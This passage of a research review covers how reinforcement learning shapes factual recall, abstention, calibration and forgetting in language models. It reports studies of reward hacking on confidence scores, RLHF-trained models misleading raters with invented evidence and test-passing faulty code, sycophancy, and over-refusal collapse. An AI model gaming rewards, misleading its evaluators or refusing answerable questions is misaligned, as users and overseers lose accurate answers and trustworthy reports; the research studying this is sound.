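The other solution is retrieval, in which a system finds a relevant document and puts it in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to store the fact. In Yang, Band and colleagues' experiment, retrieval raised the original Llama model's accuracy to 60%, slightly more than training on the synthetic text did, and combining the two gave 63%. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval made accuracy depend less on how many relevant documents the training text contained.

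Retrieval takes less compute than generating 350 synthetic tokens for every original token, and it is easier to correct when a source is wrong. But it works only if the system can find the right document. Neither retrieval nor synthetic training text can draw on a concert programme that nobody has put online.

### Rewards for writing useful training text

Reinforcement learning can still help add facts if it rewards the way a model studies. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of implications. The researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each set, then ask that copy questions about the passage without showing it the passage. They train the original model on the sets that led to the best scores, so that it learns to write better ones.

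In the main test, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passages alone. Training on text it wrote itself raised this to 39.7%, and two rounds of reinforcement learning on how to write the text raised it to 47.0%. Training on text from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, resulted in 46.3%.

The missing facts came from the passages, and the reward taught the model to turn a passage into text it could learn from. This makes the sampling limit much less severe, because the model doesn't have to guess an unknown birthplace. It only has to write some versions of the passage that are more useful than others, and it can apply this skill to new passages whose facts were never in the reward.

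Calculating each reward takes a lot of compute, because it requires fine-tuning and testing a separate copy of the model. In the experiments, learning new passages one after another also gradually damaged what the model had learned from earlier ones. For a developer with millions of obscure documents, a fixed method of rewriting may be more practical for now.

### Rewards during pretraining

*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) argues for using rewards during pretraining, because learning to predict human text first can give a model poor reasoning habits that later reinforcement learning can't undo. The main evidence comes from Go on a small 9×9 board. An agent that learned only from rewards won every game against one that imitated strong human players. Against agents that imitated first and then trained on rewards, it won 66% of games,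 or 92% when a stronger penalty kept the opponent closer to what it had learned by imitation.

Go is a favourable case for reinforcement learning because the rules fit on a page and the computer can play out any position, so an agent can discover everything it needs by playing. Copying human players' habits may hold it back, and it doesn't need any facts about the world that only they know.

Han and colleagues consider reinforcement learning from scratch infeasible for language, with its vocabulary of around 40,000 tokens. An untrained model choosing tokens at random would produce a particular three-token town name about once in 64 trillion attempts. Han and colleagues propose training first on artificial tasks with few tokens and gradually increasing the difficulty. Even then, the reasoning network in their design would learn to retrieve facts about the world from a large external memory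 rather than store them itself.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried a less radical approach on real language models in *RLP* (2025). The model writes a short thought before predicting the next token of an ordinary document. The reward is how much the log probability of the true token increases compared with a prediction made without the thought. Every position in the text can therefore provide a reward, without a separate grader. The gains they highlight are on mathematics and science benchmarks.

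This reward favours thoughts that make the next token easier to predict. If a document mentions the composer's teacher and conservatory, a good thought might connect them to his home town. But if the model knows nothing that points to the town, no thought will reliably raise the town's probability, so there is nothing to reinforce. The ordinary next-token loss is highest in that case, and training on it adjusts the weights to predict the town, whether or not the model could have worked it out.

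## Can rewards teach a model to say "I don't know"?

If a model has stored nothing about the composer's birthplace and can't look it up, "I don't know" is the best answer it can give. Reinforcement learning can make a model say this more often, but the usual reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, makes it say this less often. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B that differed only in the reward. One copy got no more reward for declining than for a wrong answer. It never declined, and it got 37% of test questions right and 63% wrong. The other copy got more reward for declining than for a wrong answer. It declined nearly half the questions and got about 20% wrong, but it got only 31% right.

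### Why the usual reward favours guessing

Suppose the model's best guess at the town has a 40% chance of being right. Under the usual reward, the guess earns 0.4 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right beats declining, so a model that maximizes its reward will never decline.

The effect is visible in a single GRPO group. Suppose eight rollouts contain one right answer, six wrong ones and one "I don't know". The "I don't know" has the same advantage as the wrong answers, about −0.38, so training makes it less likely. If none of the eight is right, all the rewards are equal, so nothing changes. A group can therefore make declining less likely, but never more likely.

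The tests that developers use to compare models have the same flaw. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists ten popular ones, and nine give no credit for "I don't know". The paper proposes stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions. A right answer then scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If an answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

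p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the target.

| Confidence target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of an answer held at 40% | Expected score of an answer held at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

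(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

The instructions should state the target because the right amount of caution depends on the use. Someone playing a pub quiz wants every guess, while a lawyer preparing a court filing doesn't. If the instructions don't state it, a developer has to pick one level of caution for everyone.

The rule also assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. If a model is 80% sure that a person was born in a town that is actually a namesake's birthplace, it will give that wrong answer when the confidence target is 0.75. The penalty will discourage such mistakes only if training includes enough of them.

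### What reasoning training does to refusals

Reinforcement learning for reasoning mostly uses math and code problems that all have answers, so "I don't know" never earns a reward. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition problems and then asked them questions that nobody could answer, such as problems with a missing number or "where are all aliens located?". After training, all four models declined to answer much less often than before. None declined more than 16% of the questions in any of the three test sets, and most declined about 1% or less.

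The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Llama 3.1 8B went from declining 1% of the unanswerable factual questions to 70%, although this training used only mathematics problems. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by a few points, and by up to 10 points on one small set of competition problems. Faulty training data may explain some of that loss. About 13% of a sample of the altered problems failed the researchers' check, so training probably rewarded some refusals of problems that had answers.

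The method barely worked on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which still declined only 1% to 4% of the unanswerable mathematics problems. This may be because the model almost never wrote "I don't know", so the grader had almost no refusals to reward. Shi and colleagues tried to avoid this by adding an instruction to every question to reply "I don't know" when the model doesn't know the answer. Developers can also fine-tune the model on example refusals first. But the small model may also have been unable to tell which problems were unanswerable.

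An unanswerable question also differs from an obscure one because a careful reader can find the problem in the question itself, such as a missing number. The wording of a question about the composer doesn't show whether a particular model can recall him. All five sets of answerable test questions were mathematics, so the results don't show whether the models also began refusing ordinary factual questions. One model declined 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, but it may have either recognized that they were unanswerable or refused factual questions in general.

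Reasoning models can also make more false claims in long answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. An automatic checker split each answer into claims and searched the web for evidence. It found support for 45% of DeepSeek-R1's claims, compared with 55% for its counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, and for 38% of QwQ-32B's, compared with 51% for Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics and code neglected factual accuracy, though they didn't test this by varying the training.

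This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that R1 beat V3 by 24 points on questions about medical codes. But those were multiple-choice questions, where the model has to find one fact. A long answer gives it dozens of chances to add a doubtful claim, and a model that has learned always to produce an answer may add more of these claims.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes scoring the reasoning as well as the final answer. A language model checks whether supplied evidence supports each sentence of the reasoning, and the result counts towards the reward. A correct answer reached through an invented teacher and conservatory would then get a lower reward than one reached through true facts.

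Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 evaluations as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more than others. Tests by Wei and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's reasoning models of that year rarely declined to answer. Averaged over four question sets, o3 gave wrong answers to 33% of questions and declined fewer than 1%, while GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 28% and declined about 7%. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model without reasoning training, got 29% wrong and declined about 21%. o3 and GPT-5 each answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly and Llama only half, so a model can give many more correct answers than another and still give about as many wrong ones.

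### Scoring refusals between right and wrong answers

*TruthRL* gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the threshold rule with a target of 0.5. Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows average results when the models were given no documents. The two-valued reward gave −1 for both wrong answers and refusals, which has the same effect in GRPO as giving both 0. The fine-tuning with refusals used "I don't know" as the correct answer to any question the model had failed 256 times.

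| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Wrong | Declined | Qwen2.5 7B: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with refusals | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

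On Llama, the two methods that teach refusals both led the model to decline nearly half the questions, but the model trained with the three-valued reward gave 31% right answers and the fine-tuned one only 20%. Reinforcement learning was therefore better at choosing which questions to decline, perhaps because the fine-tuning labels became outdated as the model changed.

Compared with the two-valued reward, the three-valued reward prevented about seven wrong answers for every right answer lost on Llama, and about six on Qwen. Most people asking about facts they can't easily check would probably accept that trade. The loss of right answers was proportionally larger on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Llama's share of right answers fell from 16.4% to 8.2%, and Qwen's from 13.2% to 3.6%. Some of this loss is intended, since a model should decline when its best answer has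 only a one-in-five chance of being right.

This is a problem for facts that a model has stored but seldom recalls. Wei and colleagues say that groups with at least one right answer discourage refusals, but under their formula a refusal has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. In the group with one right answer about the composer, six wrong ones and one "I don't know", the average reward is −5/8. Before scaling, the right town therefore has an advantage of +1.625, "I don't know" has +0.625 and each wrong town has −0.375. Training on this group makes both the right town and the refusal more likely.

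Whether the model learns to give the right town or say "I don't know" may depend on how often each appears in the rollouts. If the right town appears in 10% of rollouts, it is missing from 43% of groups of eight, and in those groups only "I don't know" can gain. As refusals become more common, the right town appears less often, so there are fewer chances to reward it. The model could therefore learn to decline a question that more training with the usual reward might have taught it to answer.

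Developers can move the threshold by changing the score for declining. If declining scores *a* points, answering has the higher expected score when *p* is greater than (1 + *a*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of *a* on CRAG, this time with retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Reward for declining | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
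| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model responded in the expected direction each time. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for refusing is best, but they judge this by right answers minus wrong answers, which also counts a refusal as 0. If a refusal is worth half a point to the user, a reward of +0.5 scores 51.6 points per hundred questions, compared with 49.2 for a reward of 0.

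### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how sure it is, leaving the decision about whether to trust the answer for later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. Their reward subtracts the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong):

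reward for a right answer = 1 − (1 − q)²

reward for a wrong answer = −q²

If an answer is right with probability p, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and that highest reward is p². For an answer with a 40% chance of being right, stating 0.4 earns 0.16 on average, while stating 0.9 earns −0.09. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

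The extra point for a right answer is essential. With the Brier score alone, a model that honestly reports 40% confidence in its answer loses 0.24 points on average, while one that gives an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence loses nothing. Some scoring rules fail even with the extra point. Under a logarithmic score, the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit, and an honest answer at 40% confidence earns about −0.27 on average, which is still less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this behavior confidence reward hacking and found it in training on real question sets.

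Tan and colleagues also connect such rewards to the threshold rule. Stating a confidence of 0.6 amounts to answering at every target below 0.6 and declining at every target above it. Adding up the model's scores over all targets, weighting each target t by 2(1 − t), gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Training on stated confidence therefore trains the model for every target at once. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* builds on this idea with a model that declines whenever its stated probability falls below a threshold chosen by the user.

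Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which come with paragraphs of text, and removed some of the paragraphs the model needed. They also tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
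|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Usual reward, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with the usual reward, the model seems to have output a confidence of almost 100% every time, since a model that always outputs 100% and is right 63% of the time has a calibration error of 0.37. The Brier reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point.

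It was much less successful on the other sets, where stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. The model may have learned from HotpotQA to lower its confidence when a paragraph was missing, which doesn't require judging its own memory. That average also combines obscure trivia with school mathematics, so the error on rare facts alone could be higher or lower.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that a model may also state quite different confidences for answers that mean the same thing. The paper drops stated confidence and instead rewards the model when its right answers agree with one another and its wrong answers don't. How often the model repeats an answer then measures its confidence. In the composer example, this reward would favour varying the 40% of answers that give the same wrong town. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps stated confidence and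 the Brier score, but has the model rate its reasoning as well as its answer.

### When a model refuses almost everything

A penalty for wrong answers can push a model into declining questions it could answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and the model gets 40% of the training questions right. It loses an average of 1.4 points per answer, so it can improve its score quickly by becoming less willing to answer anything. It should still answer the questions it is 90% sure of, but it can become less willing to answer those too, because the same weights affect its willingness on every question.

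Once the model declines nearly every question, it has trouble recovering, because answering is now rare and, like a rare right answer, gains probability slowly. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model pulls it back towards answering, but Che and colleagues show that this pull also weakens as answering becomes rarer. Meanwhile the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so a developer who watches only the reward will see steady improvement.

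GRPO adds another distortion by dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. In a group with seven refusals and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's scaled advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1, 3 or 9. A single right answer among seven refusals gets +2.65. Once most responses are refusals, the model therefore learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, even if the developer set the penalty at 3 or 9 to require 75% or 90%.

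The proofs cover simplified models, and Che and colleagues say that their main theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary language model. When they trained a real model with 1.5 billion parameters, it stopped answering questions it could still solve within ten training steps. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also stopped but eventually started answering again. They recommend training the model to always answer and report its confidence, using a reward like that of Damani and colleagues. The threshold would then apply only when people use the model.

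Similar collapses have occurred in other studies. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule-based one, the model declined about 96% of questions and gave almost no right answers. A strict rule rejects right answers in unexpected wording, which makes answering seem worse than declining. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes an even more extreme case in models that learn to use a search engine. A reward of only 0.05 for refusing led to 99.9% refusals when training started from scratch, perhaps because an untrained search agent finds right answers so rarely that even a tiny guaranteed reward is worth more than trying to answer.

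*KARL* (2026) tries to prevent this by training in two stages. The model first explores what it can answer, then learns when to decline. This order makes sense for facts the model knows only weakly, because training can strengthen the right answer before refusals replace it. *KARL* uses the sampled answers to judge whether the model currently knows the answer, and adjusts the reward for declining accordingly.

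*REIN* (2026) uses a similar test, in which a question counts as within the model's knowledge if at least one answer in the group is right. According to the paper, a group with no right answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent. The composer's birthplace would pass this test in only slightly more than half of groups of eight, so the test could favour an answer in one pass through the data and a refusal in the next. The test is also very lenient, because it would discourage refusals about the composer even when seven of eight answers name the wrong town, whereas the threshold rule would favour declining until training has made the right town much more likely.

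### Leaving doubtful claims out of long answers

In a biography of the composer, a model can simply leave out his birthplace. Chen and colleagues designed a reward for such answers, using the number of claims T and the number F for which a web search found support:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. The third rewards quality, which a language model judges by comparing the answer with one from the model before training. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and quality count.

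The accuracy term sets its own threshold for adding a claim. If F of an answer's T claims are right, adding one that is right with probability p changes the term's expected value from F/(T + 1) to (F + p)/(T + 2). This is an increase only if p is greater than F/(T + 1). If eight of ten claims are right, for example, a new claim must have more than about a 73% chance of being right. The threshold rises as the answer gets more accurate, so a model with a few certain facts has little incentive to add an uncertain one. This suits readers who want no errors, but it also favours short answers.

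After some supervised fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of this reward. A separate, stronger model judged how often each trained model's answers beat those of the original model.

| Reward | Supported share of claims | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
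| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training with the reward for accuracy and detail produced the best factual scores but the least useful answers. The model learned to add true but irrelevant statements. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about him, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The quality term reduced the reward for such padding.

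The results on biographies are closest to the composer example. The share of claims that were supported rose from 26% to 47%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from about 10 to 15, but more than half the claims still lacked support. The evaluation used no human checkers and relied on the same basic method as the training reward, though with different models. The web search may also have missed support for true but obscure facts. If the composer's birthplace appears only in a printed concert programme, this reward would teach the model to leave it out even if it were right.

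Searching the web for every claim is slow, although Chen and colleagues cut the time from about two minutes per answer to less than five seconds. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training by preparing a checklist of facts in advance and using a second model to judge truthfulness. The checklist covers correct facts the original model could already state, so the reward encourages the model to include what it knows without requiring facts it has never stored. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) also aims to match the content of long answers to the model's confidence.

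### Does caution carry over to rare topics?

Developers can't train a model on every obscure subject, so what it learns about declining to answer has to carry over to new ones. Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning helps with this. Wei and colleagues trained models on factual questions, then tested them on school mathematics problems. The model that had learned refusals through fine-tuning declined 91% of the problems, although the original model could solve 83%. The model trained by reinforcement learning with the three-valued reward declined only 3% and solved 85%.

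None of these studies sorted its test questions by how often their subjects appear in training text, so they don't show whether a model judges its knowledge of rare facts as well as that of common ones. A model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident about rare topics. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on every question, and 90% of the questions are about common topics. If it is right 84% of the time on those and 44% of the time on rare topics, it is right 80% of the time overall, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But at a confidence target of 0.75, it would answer every question about a rare topic and get more than half of them wrong.

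## How can reinforcement learning damage what a model knows?

Reinforcement learning can make a model worse on obscure subjects in two ways. A grader that lacks the correct answer, such as the birthplace of a little-known composer, may reward a wrong one. Training on one set of questions can also make the model forget facts that none of those questions mention.

### Graders that lack the answer

A model can grade answers reliably when it has the correct ones. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that a grading model with reference answers agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of sampled answers to questions with one right answer, and on 99.3% for questions with several. Yang and colleagues' grader, which also had reference answers, accepted no wrong answers in their check.

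A grader without a reference answer has to rely on its own knowledge. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, warns that grading models may invent facts, prefer outdated answers and judge specialist work superficially. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that a grading model's marks on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber differed substantially from those of human assessors, and that fluent, professional writing could hide serious errors. Some of the disagreement may have come from differences in judgment rather than missing knowledge, because legal writing has no single right answer.

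These results don't show how a grader's accuracy changes as topics get rarer, which is what matters most here. Researchers could measure it by giving a grading model right and wrong answers without references and sorting the questions by the number of relevant documents in its training text.

Systematic grading errors do much more harm than random ones. If a grader randomly accepts each right answer 60% of the time and each wrong one 40% of the time, the right town still earns 0.2 points more than a wrong town on average, so training moves in the right direction, only more slowly. But if the grader confuses the composer with his namesake, and so accepts the namesake's town 90% of the time and the right town 20% of the time, training makes the model more confident in the wrong town. Extra rollouts average out random errors but reinforce this one. Such mistakes seem most likely on obscure subjects,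 where the grader and the model may both have been trained on the same faulty web page.

Human raters have a similar problem. Suppose they don't know a composer's birthplace, and 70% of them prefer "He was born in" followed by a town to "I'm not certain, but it may have been" followed by another. A reward model that matches their choices scores the confident answer about 0.85 higher (log(0.7/0.3)). It applies the same preference to other questions, so it can reward confident answers about other composers too.

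### Raters and persuasive answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human preferences makes wrong answers harder to spot. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained the model with reward models built from human judgments. Then 35 people with experience in reading and question answering had three minutes per question to decide whether the model had chosen correctly.

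With a reward model built from general chatbot preferences, training raised the share of answers that raters approved by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed the model's accuracy. The raters' error rate rose from 41% to 48%. With a reward model built from judgments on the same kind of task, the error rate rose from 43% to 59%, which is worse than chance. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In a similar experiment on programming, models learned to write faulty programs that still passed the raters' simple tests.

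This study is no longer good evidence for the size of the effect, or even for its presence in ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. They think these bugs could explain much of the result, and when they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

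That incentive should be stronger for obscure facts than it was in this experiment. Wen and colleagues' raters had the passage but too little time to read it properly. A rater judging the composer's birthplace may have no source, in which case more time wouldn't help.

Preference training can also encourage sycophancy, which means agreeing with users instead of correcting them. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive, long or sycophantic, and in which a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. Almost any rater will notice when a model agrees with a user that Paris is the capital of Italy, but a rater who doesn't know where the composer was born may prefer an answer that agrees with a user's wrong birthplace. Raters therefore seem more likely to reward mistaken agreement on rare topics. A model trained this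 way might name the right town when asked an open question but switch when a user suggests another.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Developers can do without graders by using the model's own answers as the reference. *TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, takes this approach. The model answers a question many times, and the training program treats the most frequent answer as correct and gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it. The method produced large gains on mathematics problems without reference answers.

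In the composer example, the most frequent answer is the wrong town. In a large group of rollouts, 40% name that town and score 1 point each, while the 10% that name the right town score 0. GRPO gives the wrong town a scaled advantage of about +1.2 and every other answer, including the right town, about −0.8. If the reference answer were correct, the right town would get +3.

A larger vote makes the wrong town more likely to win. With 64 rollouts, the right town has only about a one in ten thousand chance of beating it. Each round of training also increases the wrong town's lead in the next vote.

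Majority rewards can raise average accuracy while erasing weak knowledge. Suppose we ask a model 100 questions. On 50 of them, its most frequent answer is right and appears in 60% of samples. On another 30, like the composer's birthplace, its most frequent answer is wrong and appears in 40% of samples, while the right answer appears in 10%. It never answers the other 20 correctly. Its accuracy on a single sample is 33%. If training makes the model always give its most frequent answer to each question, accuracy rises to 50%, but the number of questions it can ever answer correctly falls from 80 to 50.

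The method therefore works best where the right answer is usually the most frequent one. This is common in mathematics, because calculation mistakes tend to produce many different wrong numbers. Factual mistakes are more likely to match when they come from confusion with a namesake or from a widely copied error. Majority voting barely helped Yang and colleagues' untrained models on factual questions, so majority rewards could achieve little more on each question taken separately. Training on some questions can also help with others. Zuo and colleagues report models that did better than their own original majority vote, but this was in mathematics, where a model can improve a method and apply it to the next problem.

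A developer could train only on questions where the vote is nearly unanimous. That would exclude the composer question, at 40%, but it would still include any error that the model makes 95% of the time.

### When even random rewards help

A model's scores can rise even when the rewards are wrong. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers. The Qwen2.5-Math models improved nearly as much as with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models mostly didn't benefit.

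The researchers think this happened because training brought out the Qwen models' existing habit of writing their reasoning as computer code, which tended to go with right answers. Random rewards favour no answer on average, but GRPO limits how far probabilities can change in one update, and that limit can favour what the model already does most. If the same thing happened with facts, it would favour the wrong town for the composer.

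Studies that train Qwen models with majority rewards therefore need a comparison with random rewards, because almost any reward might have caused the same improvement. The same caution applies to Zhang and colleagues' recall experiment with 208 questions, which used only a Qwen model. Yang and colleagues saw gains on Natural Questions with Llama and OLMo as well as Qwen, so a quirk of Qwen probably doesn't explain them.

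A random reward carries no information about where a composer was born. If training with one raised a model's score on factual questions, the model must have changed how it recalls or words its answers.

### KL divergence and RL's Razor

Even with perfect grading, training changes weights that the model also uses for other questions. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that the resulting forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's answers on the new task. They measure the distance with KL divergence:

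KL = sum over all answers of: original probability × log(original probability / new probability)

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and becomes very large when training nearly eliminates an answer that the original model often gave.

Suppose the composer worked in both Leipzig and Dresden, and a model has to name one city where he worked. It starts at 60% for Leipzig, 20% for Dresden and 20% for a wrong city. One training method leaves it at about 74%, 25% and 1%. Another uses examples that all say Dresden and leaves it at 1%, 98% and 1%. Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one is about 0.43 for the first and 2.74 for the second.

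On-policy training tends towards the first result because it works with answers the model already gives. Discarding the wrong answers and keeping the right ones in their original proportions changes the model as little as possible, if the change is measured with the original and new probabilities swapped in the formula. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, policy-gradient training ends at the perfect solution closest to the original model by this measure. They call this preference for nearby solutions RL's Razor. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards the answers in its examples, which may be far from the model's own.

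To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with dozens of settings each for GRPO and supervised fine-tuning. They measured forgetting as the drop in scores on six unrelated benchmarks of abilities such as common sense, general knowledge and programming. These scores barely changed as the model improved on the new task with GRPO, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

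A much smaller network made it possible to look for the cause. The network first learned to classify pictures of digits and clothing, then was trained further to label digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a right answer for a picture of an even digit, so the network could succeed in many ways. KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while the size of the weight changes explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

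When supervised fine-tuning used the correct labels that would change the small network's answers least, it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is the best evidence that the training method itself isn't what matters. Supervised fine-tuning can cause just as little forgetting if its examples are close to what the model would have written.

There is less room for this effect when a question has only one right answer, such as the town where someone was born. Reinforcement learning can keep the model's usual wording, but it still has to move most of the probability to the right town, as any successful method would. Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't yet explain how larger changes on a new task disrupt older knowledge, and don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

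### Testing the explanation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), then tested it on the other two, as well as on mathematics and safety. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

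| Model and trained task | Supervised fine-tuning: gain | Supervised fine-tuning: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

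Losses of nearly 40 points suggest that these fine-tuning runs were harsher than a careful developer would accept. In tests on smaller models, a lower learning rate reduced the damage, but the models then learned less of the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison is fairer in this respect, because they tried many settings for both methods.

Both studies suggest that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it trains on-policy, using answers written by the current model. Models trained with a simpler algorithm that lacks GRPO's advantage estimates forgot about as little in most cases, and removing the penalty for drifting from the original model usually made no difference. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the protection of older abilities didn't come from penalizing wrong answers. Chen and colleagues avoided most of the forgetting in supervised fine-tuning by having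 the current model write new examples at the start of each pass through the data. Examples written only once, by the original model, didn't prevent the forgetting. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that fresh answers mattered far more than penalties for recall. Developers may therefore be able to get better recall and less forgetting without full reinforcement learning.

Findings differ on how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. For two smaller models, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between the two measures, which explains about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The correlation combines three tasks with KL values from below 10 to above 1,000, so KL divergence might predict forgetting better within each task.

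In each of the six combinations of model and task, GRPO had both the smallest KL divergence and the least forgetting. But between supervised fine-tuning on the original model's answers and supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, the run with the larger KL divergence forgot more in only two of the six. KL divergence seems to separate reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning well, but it poorly predicts which of two supervised fine-tuning runs will cause more forgetting.

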